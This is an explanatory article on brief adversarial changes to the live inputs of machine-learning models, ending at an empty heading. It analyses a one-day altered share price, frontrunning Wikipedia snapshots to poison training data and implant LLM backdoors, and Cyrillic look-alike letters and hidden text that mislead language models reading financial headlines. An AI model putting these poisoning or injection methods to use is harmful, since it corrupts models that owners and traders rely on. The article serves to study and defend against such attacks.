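# Brief Adversarial Changes to a Model's Live Input, and Whether They Can Be Detected

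## What counts as a brief perturbation of a live input

A brief perturbation is a deliberate, short-lived change to the data that a machine-learning model receives while in use. For example, a share-trading program might take in each share's closing price every evening, forecast the next day's price, and buy or sell on the forecast. Suppose a share closes at 100.00, and an attacker on the connection between the broker and the program changes the figure to 100.50. The program receives the false price only once, and every later price is correct. But by the time the next price arrives, the program may have bought the share, and it can't use that money for the trades it would otherwise have made.

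*The Ephemeral Threat* (Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, 2025) named these changes ephemeral perturbations. *SAMLAF*, a summary of the same project by Apruzzese and Rizvani, requires the change to be small and to affect only one of the time units the model analyses. In the project's simulated portfolio of 38 shares, more than 60 per cent of the changes tested lowered the final return. Terms from other fields include "transient signals" in statistics and "short-lived adversarial perturbations" in computer vision. "Brief perturbation" covers all of these, including changes that last longer than one step, such as a few frames of video or a fraction of a second of sound.

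### The definition and its four quantities

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit a set of past examples. The owner then runs the model on new data, which engineers call inference. In the simplest arrangement, the parameters no longer change during inference. A live feed is data that the model reads as it arrives, such as prices, headlines, video or sensor readings.

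A brief perturbation of a live input is an evasion attack that lasts only a limited time. Security researchers use "evasion" to mean the use of adversarial examples, which *Taking Over the Stock Market* (Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues, 2020) describes as data maliciously modified so that a model misclassifies them. The modification may be too slight for a person to notice, and one that fools a particular model often fools others trained on different data. The US standards agency, NIST, lists evasion alongside poisoning and privacy attacks in its taxonomy.

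Let x_t be the genuine input at step t. The model receives

x_t + d_t, where d_t is nonzero only for t = v, v + 1, …, v + N − 1.

The feed is clean before step v and again from step v + N. For video, x_t is a frame and d_t holds the change to each pixel. For text, the plus sign is only shorthand for replacing one string of characters with another. Statisticians use nearly the same model. In *Sequential Detection of Transient Signals in High Dimensional Data Stream* (2022), the observations are random draws with mean 0, except on L consecutive steps, when the mean is μ. The traditional theory of change detection sets L to infinity, which makes the change permanent, whereas the attacks treated here are temporary.

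Four quantities describe such an attack: the duration N, the size of d_t, the starting time v, and the number of repetitions.

Whether a perturbation is brief depends on how often the system takes a step. One day is a single step for a program that trades on daily closes. For the minute-by-minute traders that Nehemya and colleagues attacked, a trading day is several hundred steps, and a camera running at 30 frames a second records about 2.6 million frames in 24 hours. A one-day change is therefore the shortest possible for the daily trading program and close to permanent for the camera, so no fixed duration separates brief from long. A workable rule is to call a perturbation brief if the feed is clean again within a few of the system's decision cycles.

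N also counts only how long the feed is wrong, which can differ from how long the model uses the wrong value. The models in Nehemya and colleagues' experiment used the last 25 minutes of prices for each forecast. If such a model forecasts every minute, one false minute appears in 25 successive inputs.

The size of a perturbation is easy to measure in numerical data. Nehemya and colleagues capped the Euclidean length of theirs (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) so that it would pass for normal price movement. Text has no comparable measure. In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) replaced a few Latin letters in company names with Cyrillic letters of the same shape. A reader sees no change, but the program may fail to match the headline to the company. Attackers keep perturbations small to avoid detection, but the general definition does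 not require it. An attacker could double a price for one day, although a crude filter for abnormal values would probably catch the change.

The starting time v matters because the same change can do great harm on one day and none on another. Apruzzese and Rizvani assume an attacker who cannot tell which days these are, and they note that a false price may even leave the trading system with more money in the long run. Other attackers can choose the time exactly, as in the training-snapshot case below. The defender usually does not know v, and so has to check every step for a change that may last only one step.

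A brief change may occur once or repeatedly. Rizvani and colleagues' main attacker acts on one day in a 14-month simulation. *Quickest Search for a Change Point* (2018) considers a more general pattern, with a finite but unknown number of non-overlapping changes that each last the same known time. An attacker can reuse a change that works. Nehemya and colleagues built a single perturbation in advance, and it fooled their target models when they added it to price data from later weeks. As the gaps between repetitions shrink, the brief changes become a continuous one, and the owner has many more chances to notice it.

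### Neighbouring attacks and faults

The table sets brief perturbations beside the attacks and faults that people most easily confuse with them.

| Kind | What changes | For how long | What remains to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief perturbation | Values in the live feed | N steps, then clean | The decision it caused; the false values, if someone stored them |
| Static adversarial example | An object or file, such as a road sign with a sticker | Until someone removes it | The altered object itself |
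| Continuous perturbation | Every value in the feed | As long as the attacker keeps access | A feed that is still wrong and open to comparison with another source |
| Poisoning | Training data and, through them, the parameters | Until the owner replaces or repairs the model | The altered model; the training data, if the owner kept them |
| Backdoor trigger | An input containing a pattern that a poisoned model has learned to react to | Often a single input | The poisoned model; the trigger, if someone logged the input |
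| Slowly growing bias | Values in the feed, by an amount that starts near zero | Many steps | A long record of drift, ending in a large error |
| Accidental glitch | Values in the feed, through a fault | Often one step or a few | The same as for a brief perturbation, and perhaps a fault report |

Brief perturbations differ from static adversarial examples mostly in the last column. In *SLAP*, Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2021) describe the usual adversarial patch as obvious, semi-permanent and impossible to modify once in place. They instead projected their pattern onto a stop sign. An attacker can switch off the projector, and anyone inspecting the sign a minute later will find it unaltered.

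A backdoor trigger can be brief. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes backdoor attacks as poisoning whose bad behaviour appears only under specific conditions, such as the presence of a trigger phrase. If the phrase passes through a live feed once, the feed has been briefly perturbed, but the weakness the phrase exploits was introduced during training. An investigator who finds nothing odd in the phrase could still examine the compromised model. After an ordinary brief perturbation, the investigator would find no signs of tampering in the model, because only its input was changed.

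A slowly growing bias gives the defender many observations, each of which looks almost normal, while a brief change gives very few. The two need different monitoring, and a detector tuned to sudden jumps may miss a slowly growing bias entirely.

Accidental glitches are the hardest case for the definition, because it requires a deliberate change and d_t does not record intent. The numbers alone may not be enough to distinguish a glitch from an attack. Nehemya and colleagues report that data anomalies are common in high-frequency trading and arise from software bugs, errors in transaction requests and environmental conditions. Apruzzese and Rizvani's attacker exploits this by making the false price look like a communication error between broker and client.

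### A web page edited just before a training snapshot

Wikipedia editors revert most vandalism quickly, but developers generally train language models on periodic copies of the encyclopaedia, which keep whatever was on each page when it was copied. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) worked out how an attacker could get a malicious edit copied before editors revert it. They call this technique frontrunning.

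English Wikipedia makes its copies on the 1st and 20th of each month. Parallel jobs work through the articles in numerical order, at a pace that hardly varies from one run to the next. An attacker can therefore predict when a job will reach article i:

t_i ≈ t_0 + (t_i,prev − t_0,prev),

that is, the start of the present run plus the time the previous run took to reach the same article. Allowing for errors in the prediction and in their reconstruction of past runs, Carlini and colleagues estimate that an attacker could come within an hour of the true moment on average. From 18 months of edit records they also found that about 32 per cent of reversions take longer than an hour. An edit fails if it arrives after the copying job has passed, or so early that an editor reverts it first. With the best compromise between the two, they estimate that 6.5 per cent of malicious edits would enter the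 copy. For the other languages they studied the figure runs from 0.95 to 25.3 per cent.

They calculated these figures from logs and made no edits themselves. Limits on how fast one account may edit would lower the yield, and repeated attempts on the same article would raise it.

Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant a backdoor in all of them, but 100 were not. At a success rate of 6.5 per cent, an attacker would need roughly 3,850 timed edits to get 250 poisoned documents captured. This estimate is optimistic for the attacker, because the poisoned documents in the experiment contained long runs of gibberish, which editors would quickly remove.

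Developers also filter the data they collect. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) measured how often comments posted on web pages would reach the training set in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They found comment sections on 3.4 per cent of crawled pages. Text extraction kept 71.9 per cent of injected comments, and 5.5 per cent of those survived filtering. Multiplying these rates gives an attempted injection a 0.13 per cent chance of reaching the training set.

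The effect on a model does not always last either. In Graf and colleagues' experiments, later training on clean instructions left about 40 per cent of the poison's effect in a model of 65 million parameters and under 15 per cent in one of 709 million. But *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) cites an earlier result in which a backdoor that makes a model produce garbage survived such training, even though the poison made up only 0.001 per cent of the original data.

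The timed Wikipedia edit is poisoning by the definition above, because no deployed model reads the page during the minutes it is wrong, but the copy used for training keeps the error permanently. If a chatbot looked up the same page before the edit was reverted, it would receive a brief perturbation, so one edit can be both. The classification depends on how the text reaches the model. Reverting the page corrects the chatbot's next lookup but not the training copy. One remedy Carlini and colleagues propose is to hold each copy back long enough to include trusted moderators' corrections. They estimate that extending the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of edits caught from 50 to 90 per cent.

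### A feed that also retrains the model

Many forecasting systems retrain regularly on the data they have received. In the example of the false closing price, the price is a brief perturbation on the evening it arrives. If the owner retrains the program every month on the last 250 trading days, the price is also poisoned training data from the next retraining onwards. It stays in the training set for about a year, or about twelve retrainings, and indefinitely if the owner never discards old data. The false price never enters training if the owner rebuilds the training set each month from a corrected archive.

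The attack is then two attacks on different timescales, and a single value probably has only a weak effect on training. A price that is wrong by 5 per cent shifts a 250-day average by 0.02 per cent. The closest measurements come from language models and carry over only loosely, but they also suggest a weak effect. Souly and colleagues found that success depends on the absolute number of poisoned examples, and a single altered value supplies only one.

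If ten false prices are spread over a year, a live input that covers only a few days never contains more than one of them, but the training set contains all ten. Removing the poisoned data also does not immediately restore a model trained on it. When Souly and colleagues continued training a backdoored model on clean data, the backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

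A system that retrains on whatever its live feed delivers also gives outsiders access to later stages of training, which they would otherwise lack. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) points out that anyone can put text on the web that may enter a language model's initial training data, whereas attacks on later stages assume access that ordinary web users do not have.

### Detection before, detection after, and proof

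The question "Can anyone detect a brief perturbation?" can mean three things, and the answers can differ for the same attack.

They may mean detection before the system acts. If the program places its order m steps after the false value arrives, an alarm at step v + m or later prevents nothing, however accurate it is. *Optimal Sequential Detection of Signals with Unknown Appearance and Disappearance Points* (2021) argues that in safety-critical systems, an alarm later than the required time-to-alert seriously degrades security, so the right measure is the probability of detection within a fixed interval, not the average delay. *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection* (2026) applies the same standard to repeated short departures from normal, counting an alarm as a success only if it comes within a set window after the change begins. Even detection that is fast by ordinary measures can fail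 this standard. In the frontrunning attack, an editor who finds the vandalism within an hour may still be too late because the copying job has already passed.

An attack can be detected at any time afterwards, but only if records exist and someone has a reason to check them. For a closing price, the owner can easily subtract the published price from the price in the program's log, and any difference is d_t. For a camera, there may be no second recording of the scene to compare. The harder problem is that the owner may have no reason to check. In the main experiment, the trading system still made money after the attack, but less than before, and Rizvani and colleagues conclude that its owner would probably never notice the loss.

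Proving that an attack caused the change takes still more evidence. Carlini and colleagues looked for real cases of a related technique, in which an attacker buys an expired web domain and replaces the images that a training set links to. They searched a collection of about three million images for domains whose owner and content had both changed. They found one, which belonged to a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. With a stricter comparison, which flags any change to a file, they found two more. In both cases, the registration had lapsed and the site had re-encoded its images. In a larger collection, they counted more than 170 million changed images, examined a few thousand domains, and found none that looked malicious.

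False content can be just as uninformative. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) finds that invented financial news misleads trading agents through signs of credibility that real news also carries, and concludes that a defence must verify a story's source. Likewise, for the share that closed at 100.00, a gap of 0.50 between the broker's archive and the program's log proves that the figure changed on the way, but not whether a person or a fault changed it. The records of the connection might show which, if anyone kept them.

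## One altered price in a trading system's data feed

For *The Ephemeral Threat*, Rizvani and colleagues built a share-trading program, ran it on about two years of real prices, and then reran it with a single price changed to see how the final profit differed. Apruzzese and Rizvani report that the initial search for earlier work covered more than 7,000 papers from leading venues and 390 more from a wider search, and that only five dealt with weaknesses specific to machine learning in trading programs (Rizvani and colleagues put the number at six in 2026). They fault these papers partly for assuming unrealistic attackers and measuring errors in a model's output instead of the money gained or lost, which is what the owner of a trading program cares about. They also found no open-source trading program good enough to justify real use, so they wrote their own and published the code.

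### From the broker's price to the portfolio

Each day, the broker sends the program the latest prices, a neural network forecasts each share's price for the next day, and a trading rule turns the forecasts into orders, making at most one decision per share. The orders change the portfolio, which consists of the program's shares and remaining cash.

The network is an LSTM ("long short-term memory"), a type of neural network for sequential data. It reads the last 50 days of prices in order. After each day it updates a set of internal numbers that summarise the sequence so far, and it makes its forecast from the final summary. A false price is only one of 50 prices, but on the evening it arrives it is also the most recent. It stays in the 50-day window for about ten weeks unless the owner's software replaces it with the correct figure.

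A wrong forecast costs nothing until the trading rule acts on it, and the rule can magnify a small error. When Rizvani and colleagues rebuilt the program in 2026 for their study of altered headlines, they used a simple threshold. Let P be today's price and F the forecast for tomorrow. The predicted change is

s = (F − P) / P.

The program buys if s is above a threshold τ. If s is below −τ, it sells short, selling borrowed shares to profit from a fall. Otherwise it holds cash.

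Today's price enters this rule twice, once directly and once through the forecast. Suppose a share closes at 200.00, the forecast is 201.20 and the threshold is 0.5 per cent. The predicted rise is 0.6 per cent, so the program buys. Suppose an attacker then changes the closing price to 201.00 and the forecast moves only to 201.24. The forecast changes by 0.02 per cent, but the predicted rise drops to 0.12 per cent, so the program does not buy.

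More generally, if the false price is too high by a small fraction d and the forecast rises by a fraction e, the predicted change shifts by about e − d. A forecast that hardly reacts to the false price therefore gives no protection under this rule, because the program compares a nearly correct forecast with a wrong price. If the 2025 program also compared its forecasts with the latest price, this would explain why its trades changed although its forecasts barely did.

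### What the attacker can and cannot do

The attacker in *The Ephemeral Threat* is a "man in the middle", someone who can intercept and change messages between the broker and the trading program. The attack doesn't change the market itself, and other traders still see the correct price.

The attacker cannot see inside the program, so they have to guess both the day and the size of the change. Someone with a copy of the network could calculate which change to the price would distort its forecast most, which researchers call a white-box attack.

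The change also can't be too large. Apruzzese and Rizvani point out that owners who notice conspicuous errors may switch to another broker, and the attacker would then lose access. A change of half a per cent might not even look like a communication error, because large US shares often move by more than this in a day. Many real communication faults, such as a missing value or a misplaced decimal point, are easier to spot.

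For the same reason, the attacker aims to reduce the owner's profit without eliminating it. The owner will examine or switch off a program that starts losing money.

### The simulation and its results

The researchers simulated the 38-share portfolio over 666 days. With correct prices throughout, the program increased its starting capital by about 25 per cent. Its Sharpe ratio, which divides the return above that of a safe investment by the variability of the returns, was positive.

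The researchers then used paired replay, running the program over the same period with and without an altered input and comparing the results. In the trials that Apruzzese and Rizvani describe, they changed only the data for one share on one day. They tried this on each day of the simulation and with changes of several sizes. They measured harm as the cumulative return of the altered run minus that of the clean run. Since the market data are otherwise identical, any difference comes from the false price, provided the program makes no random choices.

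The 666 days are probably calendar days, because the group's 2026 study counts 14 months as 420 days. If so, the period contains about 460 trading days, which gives roughly 17,500 daily prices for the 38 shares. One altered price is about 0.006 per cent of the prices the program receives.

Apruzzese and Rizvani plot three example changes of different sizes. All three had almost no effect on the network's forecasts. But the program made a different trade, which affected all its later decisions, and it finished with a smaller profit than in the clean run.

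Across all the trials, over 60 per cent of changes lowered the final return. This figure doesn't measure how far the return fell. The remaining trials include any in which the false price raised the return and any in which it made no difference because every trade stayed the same.

### Why some false prices raised the return

A false price can lead to a different trade, but the new trade isn't always worse, because forecasts of the next day's share price are often wrong. If a trading program was about to buy a share that then fell, a false price that prevented the purchase would save money.

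If the false price only reversed one decision, it would do harm as often as the original decision was right, so a program that is right 55 per cent of the time would lose from 55 per cent of reversals. But the changed trade also affects how much money the program has for later trades, and the gains and losses on those have little to do with the original error. Over hundreds of days, they may outweigh the first mistake in either direction. This should move the share of harmful changes towards one half, so a figure above 60 per cent needs some explanation.

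The forecasts may have contained useful information, so that the program did worse whenever a false price interfered with them. Or the clean run may have been lucky. It is one of many slightly different histories the program might have had over these 666 days, each ending with a different return. If it did better than 60 per cent of the others, about 60 per cent of false prices would lower the return, even if they only replaced one ordinary history with another. Researchers who need a profitable program to attack are also more likely to end up with a lucky one. Repeating the trials with other starting dates and groups of shares would help to separate the two explanations.

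The 25 per cent gain does not show whether the forecasts were any good either, because a program can make money in a rising market simply by holding shares. Comparing the gain with the return from buying and holding the same 38 shares would show how much the forecasts contributed.

### What the attacker gains

An attacker who cannot predict whether a change will help or hurt is making a bet, and the odds alone do not show whether it is a good one. Suppose 60 per cent of changes lower the return by an average of a percentage points, and the other 40 per cent raise it by an average of b. The expected effect on the owner is

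0.4b − 0.6a,

which is a loss only if b is less than 1.5a. If a and b are both one percentage point, the average loss is 0.2 points, or $2,000 on a starting capital of $1 million. If the typical rise is two points and the typical fall is one, the attacker makes the owner $2,000 richer on average.

Repetition would improve the attacker's odds. With 25 changes of equal and independent effect, each with a 60 per cent chance of doing harm, the harmful ones would outnumber the others about 85 per cent of the time. But sending 25 false prices to one program would give its owner 25 chances to notice, and would go well beyond the single day in the threat model. The attacker could instead send one false price to each of 25 firms, but this would be practical only if many of them got their data through the same compromised broker.

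The attacker also does not automatically profit from the owner's loss. To profit, the attacker would have to know what the program was about to do and trade accordingly, and this attacker does not know that. Someone with access to the broker's connection might also be able to read or change orders directly, which would probably pay better. The attack makes most sense for a rival or saboteur who wants to do damage without drawing attention and can accept a large chance of failure.

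### Attacks that need more control

Earlier attacks on trading models give the attacker more influence over the result, but they also demand more access, money or time.

The attacker can change the market data at their source, without breaking into a connection. *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2020) considers an adversarial trader who fools other traders' automated systems into making inaccurate predictions. The trader does this by placing orders in the order book, the list of open offers to buy and sell on an exchange. Many high-speed trading models read the order book, and anyone with a trading account can add to it.

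This attack requires money instead of access. If another trader accepts an offer that the attacker placed only for show, the attacker has to honour it. Goldblum and colleagues therefore limit the size of their changes to keep the cost down. The attack also carries a legal risk, because US law prohibits spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them. The false impression lasts while the orders stand in the book. During that time every trader receives the same data, so an owner who compared two feeds would find no difference.

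Nehemya and colleagues assume an attacker who manipulates the data stream itself, as in *The Ephemeral Threat*, but aims to control a trading program's actions in real time. An attacker in live trading has no time to work out a new change for every set of prices, so they computed their reusable pattern in advance from known market data. The pattern is also targeted, meaning it pushes the model towards an output the attacker chooses, such as a forecast that the price will rise.

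The tests of the pattern covered three prediction models, both with and without access to the model under attack. The pattern does not depend on the details of any one model, so an attacker can prepare it without a copy of the victim's model. The attacker mainly needs continued access to the data stream. Adding the pattern once may produce one wrong trade, but to direct the program for a whole afternoon, the attacker has to keep adding it.

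An attacker who controls a trading program's forecast does not control whether the program makes a profit. A program that buys because of a false forecast will still make money if the price happens to rise. But an attacker who can make the program buy at a known moment can buy the share first and sell it to the program at a higher price, without predicting the market. The attacker in *The Ephemeral Threat* cannot do this.

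Some forecasting models predict a series of future prices at once, so an attacker can also target the slope of the forecast, which is its average rise or fall per day. Luszczynski (2025), in *Targeted Manipulation*, attacked a neural network of this kind, called N-HiTS, with two methods designed to change the slope. An attacker can do this without making any single day's forecast look very wrong. For example, adding 0.1 per cent to the first day's forecast, 0.2 per cent to the second and so on raises the tenth by only 1 per cent, but that could be enough to turn a predicted fall into a predicted rise.

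Luszczynski uses a definition of an adversarial attack that does not limit the change to one day. An attacker who can modify the whole price history that a model reads can produce a large effect through many small changes, while someone limited to one day has to put the entire change into a single value.

### How far the evidence goes

*The Ephemeral Threat* assumes that the attacker has access to the data feed, and all its results depend on that assumption. Connections to brokers normally use encryption that exposes any change to a message, so the attacker would have to defeat the encryption or reach the data before it is encrypted or after it is decrypted. Apruzzese and Rizvani describe trading programs as arguably highly secure, and their attack is possible only if the attacker succeeds in intercepting the data. The simulation measures only what happens after that, so it can't be used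 to estimate how often attackers would succeed.

It also covers one program in one period. The 2026 version gives some idea of how much the set-up matters. Rizvani and colleagues used price forecasts alone to trade ten shares and made 7.9 per cent in 14 months, after trading costs. This is about 7 per cent a year, against about 13 per cent for the 2025 program if its 666 days are calendar days. The shares and dates differ, so the gap has no single cause, but a program that earns about half as much may respond differently to a false price.

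Another doubt is whether the test data overlapped with the training data. According to the 2026 study, the 2025 network was also trained on prices from January 2013 to December 2023. But Rizvani and colleagues released *The Ephemeral Threat* in May 2025, so a 666-day test that had finished by then must have started by July 2023. Either the 2026 description is inexact or the test included at least five months of prices from the training data. An overlap would make the forecasts look better than they would be in real use. It could also exaggerate the harm from false prices, because interfering with a good forecast loses more money than interfering with a poor one.

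Apruzzese and Rizvani's summary compares the altered runs with the clean run but mentions no trials with ordinary, random data errors, which would be the most useful comparison to add. If a fault changed the same share's price on the same day by the same amount, the program would make the same trades and end with the same return. Because the attacker guesses the day and the size, the trials in effect test how the program handles small errors of any origin.

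Such trials would make changes of the same sizes to the same shares on the same days, but in random directions. If these changes also lowered the return about 60 per cent of the time, the result would show only that the program is sensitive to bad data, regardless of an attacker's intent. If they lowered it less often, the difference would have to come from how the researchers chose their changes, for example by always moving the price the same way.

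How much the attack matters in practice also depends on how often such errors occur naturally. If a broker already delivers slightly wrong prices several times a year, the program's normal results include their effect, and one malicious price adds little. Nehemya and colleagues found that anomalies are common in high-frequency data, but daily closing prices, which exchanges publish and many people check, may be much cleaner.

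## Altered news and web text that a language model reads once

In their 2026 study, Rizvani and colleagues added news headlines to their trading program as a second live feed and attacked the headlines instead of the prices. The program can use prices as they arrive, but it needs a language model to interpret headlines. An attacker can therefore interfere with how the model reads a headline without changing the visible words.

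### From a headline to a trade

The headlines come from Refinitiv, a company that sells financial news and data. A language model matches each headline to one of ten large US companies, or labels it "unrecognized" if none fits. The ten include Nvidia, Tesla and Exxon Mobil. The model then scores the headline from −1 (bad news for the company) to +1 (good news). In the main experiment this model is FinBERT, a model trained on financial text.

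The program averages each company's scores over the day, smooths them over a week, and combines the result S with s, the price change it predicts for the next day:

combined score = w_p · s + w_n · S.

The weights w_p and w_n sum to 1. The program uses the same threshold rule on this score as the price-only version used on s, and places its orders at the next morning's opening price.

The simulation ran from February 2024 to April 2025 with $1 million of starting capital. The program returned 19.22 per cent when it used headlines as well as price forecasts, compared with 7.9 per cent from price forecasts alone.

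### Two edits that readers do not see

The first edit swaps letters in a company's name for Cyrillic look-alikes, which computers store under different codes. The second adds a short phrase about losses and layoffs as hidden text, which is in a web page's code but which a browser does not display.

They first tried both edits on nine headlines about Nvidia from 1 August 2024. Before the edits, the FinBERT version of the program matched eight of the nine to Nvidia. With look-alike characters it matched none, although the sentiment scores barely changed. Hidden text turned seven headlines from positive to negative and made the other two, which were already negative, more negative. The average score fell from about 0.50 to −0.89.

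Look-alike characters remove a company's news for the day, while hidden text reverses it, but both can lead to the same trade. Suppose the weights are 0.99 for the price forecast and 0.01 for sentiment, the predicted rise is 0.3 per cent, the smoothed sentiment is 0.25 and the threshold is 0.005. The combined score is 0.0055, so the program buys. If losing the day's headlines lowers the smoothed sentiment to 0.18, the score falls to 0.0048. If hidden text lowers it to 0.05, the score falls to 0.0035. Both scores are below the threshold, so the program holds cash in either case.

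### What one day of altered headlines cost

The researchers again used paired replay, altering the headlines about one company on one day in each trial. They repeated this for every company and every day that had news about it.

| Result | Look-alike characters | Hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| Headlines misread | 99.1% not matched to the right company | 65.6% changed between positive and negative |
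| Mean change in return | −3.67 points | −3.18 points |
| Mean size of change, ignoring direction | 4.46 points | 3.2 points |
| Largest fall | −17.70 points | −17.7 points |
| Largest rise | +4.58 points | not reported |
| Trials that lowered the return | not reported | 77.3% |

The points are percentage points of cumulative return, so the average loss of 3.67 points is $36,700 on the starting capital. The paper's summaries give the average loss as about 3 or 3.5 per cent, and its abstract describes the 17.7 points as a fall in annual returns, although the simulation lasted 14 months. The two largest falls came from altering Tesla's headlines on 28 February 2024, perhaps because both edits stopped the same purchase. The largest rise came from altering Nvidia's headlines a day later.

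Losses far outweighed gains. For look-alike characters, the mean change (−3.67) is gains minus losses and the mean size of the change (4.46) is gains plus losses, so gains contributed about 0.4 points per trial and losses about 4.1. No trial gained more than 4.58 points, so at least 9 per cent of trials raised the return. For hidden text, the two averages are almost equal in size, so nearly every trial that changed the return lowered it. In the earlier price experiment, just over 60 per cent of changes did harm.

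These losses are too large to come directly from missing some news. Headlines added 11.3 points to the return over about 4,200 combinations of company and day, or 0.003 points for each. Allowing for the week of smoothing, losing one company's news for a day should lower the return by roughly 0.02 points. The measured average loss is well over a hundred times that. A few days mattering far more than the rest would not explain the gap, because the average over all days would stay the same.

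Most of the loss must therefore come from later trades that differed after the first changed decision. These differences should produce gains about as often as losses, unless the clean run was unusually lucky, which may also have been true in the price experiment. Dropping a randomly chosen headline in each trial would test this explanation.

It is also hard to explain why look-alike characters changed at least one decision in every trial, while hidden text, which shifts the sentiment score further, affected only 77.3 per cent of trials. A threshold rule should ignore many small changes.

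The attacker in these trials also needs more access than the paper sometimes suggests. Rizvani and colleagues write that changing one headline can cause a substantial loss, but their procedure altered every headline about the company that day. A dishonest editor, one of the attackers they consider, controls only one publication's headlines, so the experiment better fits someone who intercepts the whole feed.

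### Results for ten language models

The researchers then replaced FinBERT with nine other models, which they tested in July and August 2025. They never mentioned unusual characters or hidden text in their instructions to the models.

| Model | Clean return (%) | Headlines matched correctly, clean and with look-alikes (%) | Sentiment reversed by hidden text (%) | Mean size of change in return, look-alikes and hidden text (points) | Change in confidence with hidden text |
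|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.8 | 96.7, 88.4 | 40.0 | 0.5, 0.7 | +0.31 |
| GPT-5 | 15.8 | 94.5, 50.0 | 43.0 | 2.0, 2.1 | +0.12 |
| o3 Pro | 16.5 | 95.0, 46.4 | 86.4 | 2.2, 2.4 | +0.26 |
| 4o | 16.3 | 94.9, 36.0 | 45.0 | 2.6, 2.7 | +0.18 |
| 4o-mini-high | 16.1 | 94.4, 35.7 | 80.7 | 2.6, 2.8 | +0.45 |
| 4o-mini | 15.9 | 89.4, 14.1 | 46.0 | 3.5, 3.6 | −0.04 |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 15.2 | 91.3, 12.1 | 86.0 | 3.8, 3.9 | −0.08 |
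| FinLLaMA | 19.5 | 90.9, 11.2 | 85.0 | 3.9, 4.0 | −0.05 |
| FinGPT | 17.0 | 93.2, 12.8 | 84.0 | 4.0, 4.1 | 0.00 |
| FinBERT | 19.2 | 90.0, 0.9 | 65.6 | 4.46, 3.2 | 0.00 |

OpenAI's o3 handled look-alike characters best, often recognising the Cyrillic letters and reading the name correctly without being told to look for them. GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, matched only half the headlines with look-alike characters. Hidden text still reversed o3's reading of 40 per cent of headlines.

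Each model also gave a confidence between 0 and 1 with its sentiment score. Under the hidden-text attack, average confidence rose for five of the ten models, stayed the same for two and fell slightly for three. An owner who checked only the low-confidence answers could easily miss the altered headlines.

This table shows the size of changes in return but not their direction, so the figures are not average losses, but the paper's text describes o3's 0.5 points as a drop. The text also reports that 55 per cent of look-alike edits affected GPT-5, while the paper's table gives 44.5 per cent of days.

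The figures for days affected have a more serious problem. With look-alike characters, the percentage of days affected equals the fall in matching accuracy, to one decimal place, for nine of the ten models. Both are 8.3 for o3 and 80.4 for FinGPT. One figure counts days and the other counts headlines, so separate measurements would rarely agree this closely. Rizvani and colleagues may have reused the headline figures instead of counting days in the simulation.

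The hidden-text results are also hard to reconcile. The edit reversed a larger share of sentiment readings for o3 Pro than for 4o-mini (86.4 against 46.0 per cent) but affected a smaller share of days (51.2 against 76.1 per cent). The headline-level results are safer for comparing models.

Rizvani and colleagues conclude that the models most resistant to attack are not the most profitable on clean news, but one clean run per model is too little to rank the models by profit. The clean returns differ by only 4.3 points from best to worst, and altering one company's headlines for one day moved FinBERT's return by slightly more than that on average.

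### Whether altered headlines would reach a real program

An edit has no effect if software removes it before the model reads the headline. The researchers examined four common tools for extracting text from web pages. Three kept hidden text, the fourth removed some of it, and none converted look-alike characters by default. Simple text cleaning defeated the researchers' look-alike edits, though attackers could choose other characters.

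They also surveyed people who work in financial technology. They sent 83 invitations in September 2025 and received 27 valid responses, including 12 from asset managers and 8 from hedge funds. Nineteen respondents said that using AI for sentiment analysis or news-driven trading was at least somewhat common in their industry. Fifteen thought it somewhat realistic that manipulated news could mislead an AI system into a wrong trade, and nine thought it very realistic.

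The researchers chose whom to invite and do not claim that the answers represent the industry. The question about risk covered any manipulated or malicious news, including ordinary false stories, and did not mention invisible edits or one-day attacks. It called for opinions about what could happen, not for known incidents.

Sixteen respondents said that data providers such as Bloomberg or Refinitiv prepare the news their trading models use. Rizvani and colleagues do not know whether these providers remove look-alike characters and hidden text. The tests of web-page tools therefore apply mainly to firms that collect headlines themselves.

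### The false Associated Press tweet of 2013

In the best-known case of brief false news in financial markets, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), a US news agency, on 23 April 2013 and announced that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The tweet, which used no invisible edits, was posted at 1:07:50 p.m. in New York, according to *Tweet Retreat* (Gandel, 2013).

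AFP's *Hackers cause stir with 'Obama injured' AP tweet* (2013) reports that the S&P 500 index of large US companies fell by 0.8 per cent and the Dow Jones index by 0.9 per cent. Both returned to their earlier levels within three or four minutes. The S&P 500 temporarily lost $136.5 billion in value, according to Reuters data cited in Business Insurance's *Hackers seize AP Twitter feed, send market moving bogus message*. Associated Press (2013) reported that oil prices and the yield on US government bonds also dipped. The AP said in a statement at 1:12 p.m. that the tweet was false.

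The $136.5 billion fall in market value disappeared when prices recovered, but the recovery did not cancel trades already made. An investor who sold at the bottom and bought back a few minutes later would have lost nearly 1 per cent.

It is less clear how much trading programs contributed to the fall. Some firms already used software that scored the words in news stories. But Eric Hunsader of the market research firm Nanex told Gandel that the first high-frequency traders did not react until 15 seconds after the tweet, while most programs respond within milliseconds. He thought people made the first trades and programs then joined the selling. Karppi and Crawford's *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash* (2016) cautions that the speed of the event and the secrecy of the programs make the causes hard to establish.

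The program in the 2026 headline experiment trades only at the next day's opening, so it would have had time to receive AP's correction, unlike a program that trades as soon as it reads the news.

The US government later charged alleged members of the Syrian Electronic Army, a group that supported the Syrian government, with hacking. The Department of Justice attributed a tweet matching this one to a member of the alleged conspiracy.

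### Visible false news and current trading agents

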